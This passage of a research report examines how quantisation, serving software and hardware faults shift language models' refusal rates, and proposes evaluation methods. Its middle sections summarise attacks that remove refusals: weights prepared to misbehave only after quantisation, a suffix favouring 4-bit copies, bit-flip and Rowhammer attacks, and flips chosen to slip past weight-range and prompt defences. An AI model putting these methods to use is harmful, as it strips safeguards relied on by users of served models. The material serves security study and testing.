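Rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, but a software fault can have much larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and September of that year.

One was a routing error, which sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, rising to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another was a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English reply.

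The remaining fault came from a mismatch in number formats. Claude computes token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into chip instructions, ran some steps in FP32 because that was faster. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was dropped from consideration. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024.

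In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more operations to FP32.

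The bug could discard a token that was far more probable than any other, so a wide decision margin, which protects a reply against ordinary rounding, gave no protection here. In principle, the bug could overturn even a firm refusal. From outside, it looked much like rounding, because the result varied with the batch. Anthropic's account covers the general quality of replies, not whether refusals changed.

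### Chat templates and providers

Two programs can also run the same model with different chat templates. A GGUF file contains its own template, while programs that load the original weights usually read the template from a separate file. If the two templates differ, the model receives different tokens for the same question.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) compared three small models across Ollama (a program that runs GGUF builds), vLLM and TGI (a serving program from Hugging Face). Moving from Ollama to either of the others lowered safety scores by 4 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning differed by only 4 to 8 points. vLLM and TGI agreed on 95.7% of labels, so changing programs doesn't always affect the results much.

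Banterhearts attributes the gap to the templates, but the weight format also differed. Ollama ran 4-bit and 8-bit builds, while vLLM and TGI ran 16-bit ones. Since 8-bit rounding seldom changes a refusal rate by more than about three percentage points, the template is the more likely cause of the largest differences. Running the same weights in the same program with each template would isolate the template's effect.

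Banterhearts also used Ollama to test whether serving several users at once affects safety, and found a change of at most 0.4 points in 39,060 samples. But in that set-up Ollama queued simultaneous requests and processed them one at a time, so the test could not have detected an effect of batching.

People who use a model through an online service usually can't see its template, weight format or kernels. Some services, called routers, pass requests for a named model to one of several providers. *The name is not the model* documents a case in which the safety of the replies depended on where the router sent the request. The problem lay in the software around the model, so checking that a provider had the right weights would not have revealed it. The paper covers one model name, one router and a sample of 100, and presents the case as proof that such failures occur, not as an estimate of how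 common they are.

### Compressing the key-value cache

Providers can also choose to quantise the key-value cache to save memory. For each earlier token *j*, the cache holds a key *kⱼ*, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is the information it contributes. The attention score is the dot product of the current token's query vector *q* with the key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length *d*:

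sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

If rounding adds an error *eⱼ* to the key, the score changes by q · eⱼ / √d. Softmax then multiplies the token's weight, relative to the others, by the exponential of that change. For example, increasing the score by 0.1 gives the token about 10% more weight. The server reads the same rounded entries at every later step, so an error in the stored version of a harmful request can affect the whole reply. Changing the order of addition usually causes a much smaller error.

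Evidence on refusals is mixed. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found that refusals collapsed at some cache settings, and that these settings differed between model families. Banterhearts' *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* found no safety effect from switching from a 16-bit to an 8-bit floating-point cache. Both results can be right if 8 bits were precise enough for the models Banterhearts tested.

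## Deliberate attacks that depend on weight format or memory chips

Ordinary rounding can shift a model's refusal rate unintentionally, but an attacker can choose the direction of the shift. Some attacks prepare the weights before release, others exploit differences between the original model and its quantised copy, and others change a few stored bits while the model is running.

### Weights prepared to fail after quantisation

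Anyone can publish a model's weights, and many people who download them convert them to 4 bits themselves. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious publisher can release a model that behaves well in tests at full precision but misbehaves after a user converts it. Egashira's team published further work on the problem in 2025. The same year, Dong, Li and Guo presented an attack called Q-Misalign, which Agnihotri and colleagues describe as benign in full precision and malicious after quantisation.

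Such attacks are possible because many different 16-bit models round to the same 4-bit copy. If the rounding levels are 0.05 apart, for example, every weight between 0.075 and 0.125 becomes 0.10. Two 16-bit models can therefore differ in nearly all their weights, and in how they behave, yet have identical 4-bit copies. A good test result for either 16-bit model doesn't guarantee a good result for the 4-bit copy.

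In Kaya's experiments, rounding errors shifted refusals by chance, but a malicious publisher can choose the original weights so that rounding produces the pattern of errors they want.

The attacker needs control of the weights before release but doesn't need access to the user's computer. The attack can work even if the user is honest and careful and the downloaded file's checksum matches that of the file testers approved. An attack prepared for one quantisation method may fail under another.

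### A suffix that favours the quantised copy

Agnihotri and colleagues tried to exploit the difference between two builds without altering any weights. They searched for a single piece of text that, when added to the end of any harmful request, would lead the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B to comply while the original refused. They then tested it on 426 requests they had not used to choose it. The table shows the percentage of requests that each build complied with, according to two judges.

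| Judge | Suffix | Original | 4-bit copy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 35.9 | 44.1 | 8.2 |
| Language model | Yes | 32.6 | 46.2 | 13.6 |
| Keyword rule | No | 38.3 | 46.2 | 8.0 |
| Keyword rule | Yes | 44.6 | 80.1 | 35.5 |

According to the language-model judge, the suffix widened the gap by 5.4 points. The copy's compliance rose by only 2.1 points, and the rest of the widening came from the original refusing more often. If we treat the four rates as independent samples, the standard error of the widening is 4.7 points, so chance could explain it, though a paired test would be more sensitive.

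The keyword rule recorded a much larger effect because it checks only for stock refusal phrases. The suffix read partly like a request for a particular output format, and the 4-bit copy often followed it. In a sample of 64 requests, the 4-bit copy's replies that opened with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. Many of these replies looked cooperative but contained little harmful content, so the language-model judge didn't count them.

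The original model became more cautious. In the same sample, its replies that opened with a refusal rose from 14 to 33, and 16 replies called the request unclear or inappropriate. A keyword rule can miss refusals worded that way, which may be why it recorded more compliance from the original model while the other judge recorded less.

Some differences were real. For example, when asked for a tweet calling climate change a hoax, the original refused and the copy wrote one. But Agnihotri's team tested only one model family and didn't look for suffixes that work only on the original, so their result doesn't show that the copy is easier to attack in general. Any two slightly different models might each have weaknesses that the other lacks.

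### What one flipped bit does to a weight

An attacker who can change a model's weights in memory doesn't need a special prompt. The damage a single changed bit can do depends on the weights' number format.

An FP16 number has the form ±1.*m* × 2^(*e* − 15), where *m* stands for the mantissa bits and *e* is a five-bit whole number. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) give the example in *SBFA* of a weight of 0.5, where *e* is 01110 in binary, or 14. Flipping the leading bit of *e* gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the last mantissa bit instead would give about 0.5005.

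The leading exponent bit adds 16 to *e*, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which is almost five orders of magnitude. One account written to support the substrate concept gives the figure as sixteen orders of magnitude, which confuses powers of two with powers of ten.

BF16 has eight exponent bits, so the same kind of flip multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In either format, a weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or "not a number". Such extreme values can make the whole computation fail, which an operator would probably notice.

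Integer formats limit the damage from a single bit flip. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* that flipping one bit of an INT8 weight changes it by at most 128 steps and can't produce infinity. In their set-up, the largest weight in each row is 127 steps from zero, so a flip can change a weight by at most slightly more than the size of the largest weight in its row. Suppose the largest weight in a row is 0.5 and another is 0.008, which INT8 stores as 2. Flipping the leading bit turns 2 into −126, which represents a weight of about −0.5. In FP16, flipping the leading exponent bit of 0.008 would turn it into more than 500.

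A well-chosen bit flip can still do great harm within that limit. *SBFA* (Guo et al.) reports that one flip in an INT8 copy of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 69% to zero. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would not have found it.

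Gao and colleagues studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Three chosen bit flips lowered one model's success rate in simulation from 88% to zero, whereas 300 random flips lowered it only to 80%. The damage from accidental memory faults is therefore a poor predictor of the damage an attacker could do.

These attacks broke the models, but others change a particular behaviour and leave the rest mostly intact. In *TFL* (2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan used fewer than 50 bit flips to make a language model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, with little effect on unrelated questions.

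### Removing refusals with a few flips

Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) showed in *PrisonBreak* that changing 5 to 25 bits can remove most of a model's refusals. They tested ten open chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, all in FP16, on 159 harmful requests. The average share of harmful replies rose from 9.1% to 89.6%, while accuracy on general tests fell by only 2.3 points. The altered models complied with harmful requests without a jailbreak prompt.

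Larger models were no safer. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 98.1% of requests after 18 flips. Models whose safety training used only example replies tended to need slightly fewer flips than models also trained on preferences.

Monitoring the refusal direction would have been a poor way to detect this attack too. In one 13-billion-weight model, Coalson and colleagues found that harmful requests activated this direction almost as strongly after the attack as before, even though the model now answered most of them. They suggest that the bit flips strengthen the tendency to respond without suppressing the signal to refuse.

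*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of attack on three models in four formats. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before the attack, after 25 flips and after 150.

| Model | Format | No flips | 25 flips | 150 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | FP16 | 13.2 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
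| | FP8 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| | INT8 | 17.6 | 51.6 | 86.2 |
| | INT4 | 16.4 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | FP16 | 5.7 | 91.8 | 86.8 |
| | FP8 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 66.7 |
| | INT8 | 5.7 | 32.1 | 79.9 |
| | INT4 | 8.2 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | FP16 | 4.4 | 79.2 | 93.1 |
| | FP8 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| | INT8 | 5.0 | 25.8 | 74.2 |
| | INT4 | 6.3 | 41.5 | 84.9 |

FP8 was the hardest format to attack and FP16 the easiest. According to the paper's abstract, attack success stayed below 50% for INT8 after 25 flips and below 65% for FP8 after 150, but the detailed results are slightly higher, at 51.6% for INT8 and 66.7% for FP8. INT4 was almost as vulnerable as FP16 in the two smaller models. In Llama-3-8B, INT4 offered some protection at 25 flips but very little at 50, when attack success had reached 82.4%.

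The limit on how much a single flip can change a weight can't explain why INT4 did worse than INT8. A flip in INT4 moves a weight by at most 8 steps, but the steps are so much wider than in INT8 that the largest possible change is about the same in both formats. Zahran's team don't establish the cause, but they found that the most damaging bits were in different parts of the model depending on the format. A defence that protects the most sensitive weights in one format might therefore protect the wrong ones in another.

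Small differences in the table are unreliable. The results depended on which sample texts guided the attack. For Phi-4-mini in FP16, changing these texts moved the best success rate within 25 flips by as much as 20 points. The results also depended on the judge. Before any flips, the main judge classified 3.8% of the replies from the FP8 copy of Llama-3-8B as harmful, while another judge classified 59.7% as harmful. Unlike Coalson's team, Zahran and colleagues don't report how well the altered models performed on ordinary tasks.

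They also quantised two FP16 models that 150 bit flips had already jailbroken. Conversion to 8 bits changed the attack success rate by no more than 3 percentage points. Conversion to INT4 lowered it from 84.9% to 39.6% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 86.8% to 62.3% in Phi-4-mini. Both rates were still far above those before the attack, so quantising a tampered model does not reliably repair it.

Zahran's team made all these changes in software. On a real machine, an attacker without permission to edit the weights needs another way to change them.

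### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a weakness in DRAM, the main type of computer memory. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. This lets a program change data that it has no permission to write to.

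Researchers had known of the problem in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. They tested four memory banks (small sections of the memory) on each of three Nvidia products. They found eight bit flips on the A6000, a workstation card, and none on the A100, a data-centre chip, or the RTX 3080. The A100 uses a different kind of memory, but the RTX 3080 uses the same general type as the A6000, so memory type alone doesn't determine the risk.

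Lin and colleagues used these flips against five image classifiers with FP16 weights, whose accuracy ranged from 57% to 80% before the attack. They made 50 attempts per classifier, each time flipping the leading exponent bit of a different weight. The most damaging single flip reduced each classifier's accuracy to about 0.1% or less.

The attack worked only with certain combinations of number format and memory chip. Of the four bit flips tested, two hit the leading exponent bit of a weight and ruined the classifiers, while the other two hit mantissa bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The same attack did little damage to FP32 models because none of the flips found on the chip lined up with the leading exponent bit of an FP32 weight.

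The attack also required the attacker to be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. Some cloud services allow this by letting several customers take turns on one GPU while their data stays in its memory. The GPU's error correction had to be off.

### Refusals removed through physical memory

Coalson and colleagues have used Rowhammer, a physical attack on memory chips, to remove language models' refusals in practice. A later version of their paper, *PrisonBreak*, reports Rowhammer attacks on five FP16 models running on an A6000 GPU.

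| Model | Harmful replies before, % | Harmful replies after, % | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 11.9 | 91.2 | 19 |
| Tulu3-8B | 8.2 | 81.1 | 20 |
| Llama2-13B | 3.1 | 77.4 | 20 |
| Llama3-8B | 6.3 | 70.4 | 25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 13.8 | 69.2 | 24 |

The team found only ten bits they could flip in the eight memory banks they tested. Two of these, both aligned with the leading exponent bit of an FP16 weight, were enough to produce every change in the table. The models lost an average of 3.3 points on general tests. The changes lasted until the operator loaded a fresh copy of the model.

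The conditions were demanding. The attacker shared the card with the victim and knew the victim's exact weights. Error correction was off, and the platform used a particular memory manager and moved idle models out of the card's memory.

Attackers can sometimes get around that last condition, because flips chosen on one model can also work on a closely related one. In a software test, flips chosen using an earlier training stage of Tulu3-8B raised the finished model's rate of harmful replies to 70.4%. Flips chosen on Vicuna-7B raised the rate for its close relative Llama2-7B to 49.1%. Between less closely related models, the success rate fell below 20%.

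Someone who has a model's weights can run a private copy and remove its refusals directly, as Arditi and colleagues did. Rowhammer would instead let them alter the model in a service that someone else runs. The service's other users would then be talking to a model that had passed its safety tests but no longer behaved as it did in those tests.

Coalson's team used this method only on FP16 models with at most 13 billion weights. In the studies described here, nobody has removed a quantised model's refusals through physical memory. Zahran and colleagues leave that to future work, and Gao and colleagues also made their changes in software.

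Defences that inspect the model helped only until the attacker adapted. Resetting any weight outside its layer's original range lowered the attack's average success rate from 87.2% to 9.6% in three models, but the rate rose to 70.2% when Coalson's team chose flips that stayed within the range. Asking the model to consider the user's intentions before answering lowered the success rate to 7.8%. It rose to 88.7% when the flips were chosen with that instruction in place.

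### Error-correcting memory and the attacks of 2026

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a small block and detects two, but may fail to detect three. It would have corrected all eight bit flips in *GPUHammer*, because each was the only one in its row. *GPUHammer* reports that enabling ECC on the A6000 takes 6.5% of the memory, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Systems with such cards leave ECC off by default.

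The risk from Rowhammer grew in 2026 with three new attacks on graphics cards, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge (The Hacker News, 2026). All three do more than damage data, and some can take control of the whole computer. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GeForge can do this only when the IOMMU, a safeguard that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, is off. Google paid the researchers who reported GPUBreach $600, which heise online takes as a sign that the company sees little danger in it.

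Error correction still stopped those attacks, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then described a way to cause far more flips. With error correction off, the method caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*, and about 378,000 on the related A5000. At that density, some blocks contain two or three flips.

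With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. Attackers could also use such errors to gain full control of the host computer. In one version, three bits flipped in the same block, and the error correction reported a successful repair but left the data wrong. Another version used the roughly 10 milliseconds between when an error was detected and when the card's programs shut down.

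*GPUThor* doesn't include an attack on a language model. It found only one undetected error in four memory banks with error correction on, whereas *PrisonBreak* needs about 20 precise changes to remove a model's refusals. Repeating the *PrisonBreak* attack directly would probably be much harder on a card with error correction on. But an attacker with full control of the host could replace the model's weights or the software around them.

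Lin and colleagues caused bit flips on four cards, all from one generation of Nvidia workstation products. They found none on the newer cards they tested, or on chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100 use. This is reassuring for large commercial services, but it doesn't prove that HBM is immune. Recent versions of HBM have built-in error correction, which can hide single flips from a tester, and a stronger attack might produce several at once.

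Phones and most laptops keep a model's weights in ordinary memory, where Rowhammer attacks have a longer history than on graphics cards. *TFL* lists successful attacks on the two latest generations of this memory, including some that defeat error correction. Coalson and colleagues expect their attack to be easier on ordinary memory than on a graphics card, because many ordinary memory chips have far more bits that an attacker can flip, but they haven't tested it.

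## Why standard safety evaluations miss these effects, and what would catch them

The case for retesting a model after changing its build rests on four premises:

1. A safety test measures the behaviour of one build.
2. Many people use a different build of the same model.
3. The two builds can behave differently enough to matter.
4. No cheaper check reliably shows whether they do.

If all four are true, we can't assume that a test result for the original holds for another build until somebody tests that build. The untested build isn't necessarily unsafe. For example, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than its original.

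### How well the premises hold

A refusal rate comes from the replies of one running copy of a model, so a test measures one build. Most people who run a model on a phone or laptop use a different build from the one its developer tested. People who use an online service get the tested build only if the company tested the system it serves.

The effect of quantisation on safety behaviour depends on the format. Most audits found that 8-bit quantisation moved refusal and harmful-reply rates by less than three percentage points, while 4-bit results ranged from no change to severe losses. After a dozen small shifts in other models, it is reasonable to expect a small shift in the next 8-bit build, so the case for testing each one separately is arguably weak. The 4-bit results vary too much to support a similar prediction.

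The argument depends mostly on the premise that simpler checks can't replace a safety test. If bits per weight or perplexity predicted which copies of a model would change in safety behaviour, an engineer could measure those and skip the test. Kaya found that neither did, and internal probes have done no better. But almost all of this evidence comes from small models, so the premise is least certain for the large models that most people use through online services.

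### Objections

One objection is that other factors affect safety more than the build does. *Q-resafe* raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 by 29.5 percentage points through high-temperature sampling alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that use several model calls to complete one task. A simple scaffold that divided the input among several calls and combined the answers caused one extra failure for every 14 cases. That increase of about 7 percentage points is slightly more than the 6.2-point shift that Kaya's judge found in 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B.

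These results are a good reason to test more conditions, but it still isn't safe to skip testing the build, because trying every temperature and scaffold on the original doesn't measure how the copy behaves. The factors also interact. Qwen2.5-3B's shift appeared when Kaya prefilled the reply, while Llama-3.2-3B's appeared only when the model generated its own opening, so a test in one format would have missed one of the shifts.

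Developers may also test the system they serve, in which case they are testing what their own customers use, at least on the day of the test. The two can differ again when engineers change the software, as Anthropic's did in August 2025 when they removed a workaround and exposed a hidden bug. A developer's tests of its own service also don't cover copies that other people make from downloaded weights.

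Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals deliberately, so a shift of a few points gives a determined attacker nothing new. Kaya accepts this and uses prefilling only to measure how firmly a model refuses, not as a realistic attack on a local copy. The shift affects ordinary users of an app that somebody else built on a quantised model. They haven't tampered with anything, but they may get harmful answers that the original model would have withheld, or have harmless requests refused.

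### Quality scores in place of safety tests

People who quantise models usually check them for ability rather than safety. *Evaluate accuracy with LM Evaluation Harness*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, shows how to compare 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 16-bit original on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which measures common sense. Advice about kernels can also focus on ability. In the forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user asked why two programs gave different token probabilities for the same model. A reply explained that their kernels differ, that this usually doesn't affect quality, and that comparing benchmark scores would confirm it. This is sound advice for checking ability, but the benchmarks may not include any harmful requests.

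*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) shows what such a check can miss. Among the models it tested, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best at 4 bits, losing only 1.7% on a set of medical exam questions. The same copy had the largest loss of refusals, 17.8%, on a set of harmful medical requests. A hospital that chose a model for its stable accuracy would have picked the one whose refusals fell most. The paper concludes that safety is independent of accuracy under quantisation. One model can't establish that, but it shows that a quantised model can keep most of its accuracy and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

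Kadadekar tested the shortcut on a larger scale, using three quality measures. BERTScore and ROUGE-L compare a reply with a reference answer, by meaning and by shared word sequences respectively, and the third estimates coherence. For each of six models, Kadadekar calculated whether safety scores tended to rise or fall with quality across the model's builds. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others.

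We would expect a similar result even if quality and safety were unrelated. The sign for each model would then be a coin toss, and six tosses all agree only once in 32 tries on average, so the signs would be mixed in about 35 of the 36 pairings. The result is evidence against a strong link that holds for every model, but it is not evidence that the link reverses from one model to another.

The nine builds that lost refusals while keeping their quality are much better evidence. A quality check would have caught the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost both quality and refusals. But a team that tests quality first and runs safety tests only on builds with suspicious results would have approved the nine builds above. Kadadekar therefore recommends running both kinds of test on every build.

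### How a safety test can hide a shift

Testing refusals directly doesn't guarantee that a shift will show up. Keyword judges are a common source of error, because quantisation often changes a model's phrasing. In Kadadekar's audit, the builds that lost the most refusals also began their refusals in more varied ways. A judge that checks for a fixed list of openings will count some of these refusals as compliance, which exaggerates the loss. Prefilling causes a different problem, because the tester has already written the part of the reply that a keyword judge checks.

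Quantisation can also affect a model used as a judge. In one test in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, each model graded its own answers, and the score of one medical model, Med42-8B, rose by 9.3% at 4 bits. The paper suggests that quantisation may have changed how the model graded rather than how well it answered. Grading every build with one fixed judge avoids this problem.

Short length limits make labels less reliable. In Kaya's prefilled test, 85% of the replies from 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B hit the 128-token limit. Kaya's labels differed from the judge's on 27.9% of the replies that were cut off, compared with 12.9% of those that finished. A longer limit takes more computing time, but it lets the judge see whether a hesitant opening leads to a refusal or to instructions.

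Multiple-choice tests can miss a broken model. Evaluation software often scores them by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, without having it write anything. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a small model quantised too aggressively could still get valid scores this way after it had lost the ability to write coherent text. Such a test also can't measure refusal, because the model never writes a response.

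Agnihotri's team found that quantisation affected subtle behaviour, such as deception, more than it affected responses to openly harmful requests. A benchmark made up only of openly harmful requests may therefore miss changes in other safety behaviour.

Small or single tests can also show shifts that aren't there. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B seemed to comply more often than the original, and the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B less often, by about the same amount. On 400 new prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's shift replicated, but Qwen3-4B's shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Researchers who test many builds and report the largest change will often see it shrink when they retest it.

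Averages can hide changes in individual answers. Fang and colleagues ran a diffusion language model ten times on a common-sense test, changing only the random seed. Any two runs disagreed on about 12% of answers, but the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.8 points. Averaging across models can also hide a net shift in one of them. When Kaya combined the prefilled results for all three models, only the 4-bit copy gave a harmful response in 138 cases, and only the original did in 112. This 1.5-point difference was not statistically significant, even though one of the three models had clearly changed.

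### What evaluation toolkits record

Judging by their documentation, the main tools can capture many of these effects but don't do so by default. This is a weaker claim than the one made by supporters of the substrate concept, who have said that no standard toolkit captures them.

LM Evaluation Harness, the toolkit in Arm's tutorial, is a widely used open-source program that runs hundreds of benchmarks on a model. Its *CLI Reference* covers the settings for the command line, and its *Entry Points* guide covers those for Python.

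| Setting | What the toolkit does by default | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | Follows the user's choice of model | The model's name and the options the user typed, with further details where available |
| Batch size | 1 | The batch size |
| Chat template | Applies none | The template, if the user asks for one |
| Random seeds | Fixed | All four seeds |
| Sampling settings | Follows the benchmark | Any settings the user changed |
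| Hardware and software | Nvidia chip | The device name, a description of the software environment and the toolkit's own version |
| Individual replies | Not saved from the command line | Every prompt and reply, if the user asks |

This record is fairly good and has improved over time. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, the research group behind the toolkit added the description of the software environment in an update. But the toolkit's defaults differ from how people use chat models. A busy server processes many requests in one batch, not one at a time, and nearly every chat service uses a template. The toolkit warns users who forget the template only if the model's name or options contain "inst" or "chat", so it would give no warning for Google's chat model gemma-2-2b-it.

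The toolkit can also test a model's weights in a different program from the one most people use. Its package page, *lm eval*, explains how to load a GGUF file through Hugging Face's software and recommends supplying a separate tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Most people run GGUF files in llama.cpp or Ollama. A test through Hugging Face's software includes the rounding error but not the kernels those users rely on, and it may not use the same chat template.

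Even researchers who study these settings can fail to record them. Fang and colleagues set out to measure how number format, chip type and batch size affect diffusion models, and an appendix lists what their saved files lack. Some files don't show which format the software used for the weights and for its confidence calculation, and some don't show the version of Python or of Nvidia's software. In three sets of runs that were supposed to vary something else, the batch size also changed from 1 to 32, so the team could not attribute the differences to a single cause. In a later experiment they recorded everything, and ten repeats of the same run gave identical results.

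LM Evaluation Harness can run, list and check tests, but it has no command to compare results, so comparing two builds prompt by prompt requires another tool. Evaluators can still find *Jagged* results by hand from the saved replies. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* describes a command that automates the comparison. It matches the results of two runs problem by problem, lists every answer that changed and tests whether more of them got worse than chance would explain. It can also stop an automated release if the drop is too large. The guide lists quantisation among the command's intended uses.

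The method comes from *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which adapts McNemar's test. That test is the standard form of the coin-toss comparisons of changed labels described earlier. The method is much more sensitive than comparing two overall scores, because both builds tend to do badly on the same prompts.

Testers have to adjust NVIDIA's command to use it for refusals. By default, a drop of less than 5 points doesn't block a release, although the command still gives a warning if the drop is statistically significant. The command flags only results that got worse, so if refusing counts as correct, a copy that refuses everything will pass. In NVIDIA's example, the tool contacts each model through a web address and receives only the replies, so whoever runs the server has to record the weight format and kernels.

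Similar software exists for Inspect, another evaluation framework. inspect-mlflow's *Evaluation Comparison* documents an add-on that matches two sets of results and applies McNemar's test. Its sample output should be read with caution, because it marks a change as significant (p = 0.048) when two of five answers got worse and one improved. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 1 here, since two to one is the most even split possible with three changes.

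### A test that would catch a shift

A better test runs the build that people will use, with the same software, chat template, batch size and sampling settings they will get. Kadadekar calls this exact-stack validation. It measures how the served build behaves, but to find out whether quantisation caused a problem, the tester also has to run the unquantised original on the same prompts.

The original model should run in the same program as the copy. Otherwise, a difference in templates or kernels could be mistaken for an effect of rounding. Such differences may explain some of the largest losses in Kadadekar's quality audit. Kaya avoided this problem in llama.cpp by converting the original to that program's format and sending both builds identical tokens.

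Comparing the original with an 8-bit copy shows how many labels change when the weights barely change. The copy's overall rate should stay close to the original's. If it shifts nearly as far as the 4-bit copy's, as Llama-2's did in *Q-resafe*, the tester should suspect the software, the template or the sampling before the number of bits.

Testing a copy on harmless prompts shows whether a copy that refuses more has become more cautious in general. Kaya used 250 plain requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. On the jailbreak-style requests, Llama-3.2-3B's copy refused 5.7 percentage points more often than the original, while Qwen3-4B's refused 8.6 percentage points less often.

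People should check some of the judge's labels without knowing which build wrote each reply. Reading every reply is seldom practical, but like Kaya, they can read every pair in which the judge labelled the two replies differently, to see whether those changes are real. They can also read a random sample of the other pairs to catch changes that the judge missed. This sample should be larger than Kaya's, and a second person should label it too.

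### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on the net shift the tester wants to detect and on the churn. Let *d* be the net shift and *c* the churn, both written as fractions. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the number of prompts is roughly

n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

The part in brackets is the variance of the change on a single prompt, which counts as +1, −1 or 0. The factor 7.85 combines the two error rates. For a shift of 5 points with 15% churn,

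n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 460

About 69 of the 460 labels would then change. For a 5-point shift, roughly 46 would change in one direction and 23 in the other. The table gives the number of prompts for other cases. Kaya's 4-bit copies had 8% to 19% churn in the prefilled test.

| Net shift to detect | 10% churn | 15% churn | 20% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 620 |
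| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 2,940 | 3,920 |

Testing both builds on the same prompts saves a lot of work. If each build complied with a little under half the prompts, detecting a 5-point shift with separate sets would take about 1,500 prompts per build. A shared set of 460 harmful and 460 harmless prompts, run on the original, the served build and an 8-bit copy, produces 2,760 replies in total.

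Failing to find a shift doesn't show that there isn't one. For Llama-3.2-3B in the prefilled test, the shift estimated from Kaya's hand labels was 0.7 points, but the 90% interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so the true shift could be large in either direction. To conclude that two builds are equivalent within 5 points, Kaya required the whole 90% interval to lie between −5 and +5. If the true shift is zero and churn is 15%, a tester needs about 510 prompts for an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

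Fang and colleagues recommend a similar rule, with the tolerance fixed before the test. The system counts as stable if the whole interval is below the tolerance and unstable if the whole interval is above it. Any other result is inconclusive, which stops a small test from passing by default.

Kadadekar estimated that batching really changes about 0.16% of safety labels. At that rate, the chance of seeing no change in *n* prompts is (1 − 0.0016)ⁿ, so a test needs about 1,900 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A test of 460 prompts would miss the effect nearly half the time.

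Even 1,900 prompts would produce only about three changes on average, too few to show whether the changes tend in one direction. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only when there are at least six changes, all in the same direction, and getting six changes would take about 3,750 prompts on average. For batching, starting with a comparison of the replies' text takes less work.

Random prompts will not reliably catch a deliberate attack. A publisher who prepares weights to misbehave after quantisation could make the bad behaviour depend on a rare phrase, and the test would reveal it only if a prompt contained that phrase.

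### Screening by how refusals begin

Kadadekar also proposes a quicker check, the Refusal Template Stability Index, to decide which quantised builds need a full safety test. It uses the finding that builds which lose refusals also tend to lose their stock openings. The index measures four changes from the original: how many refusals share the most common opening, how many different openings there are, how evenly the refusals are spread among them, and how long the refusals are. The formula is

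index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

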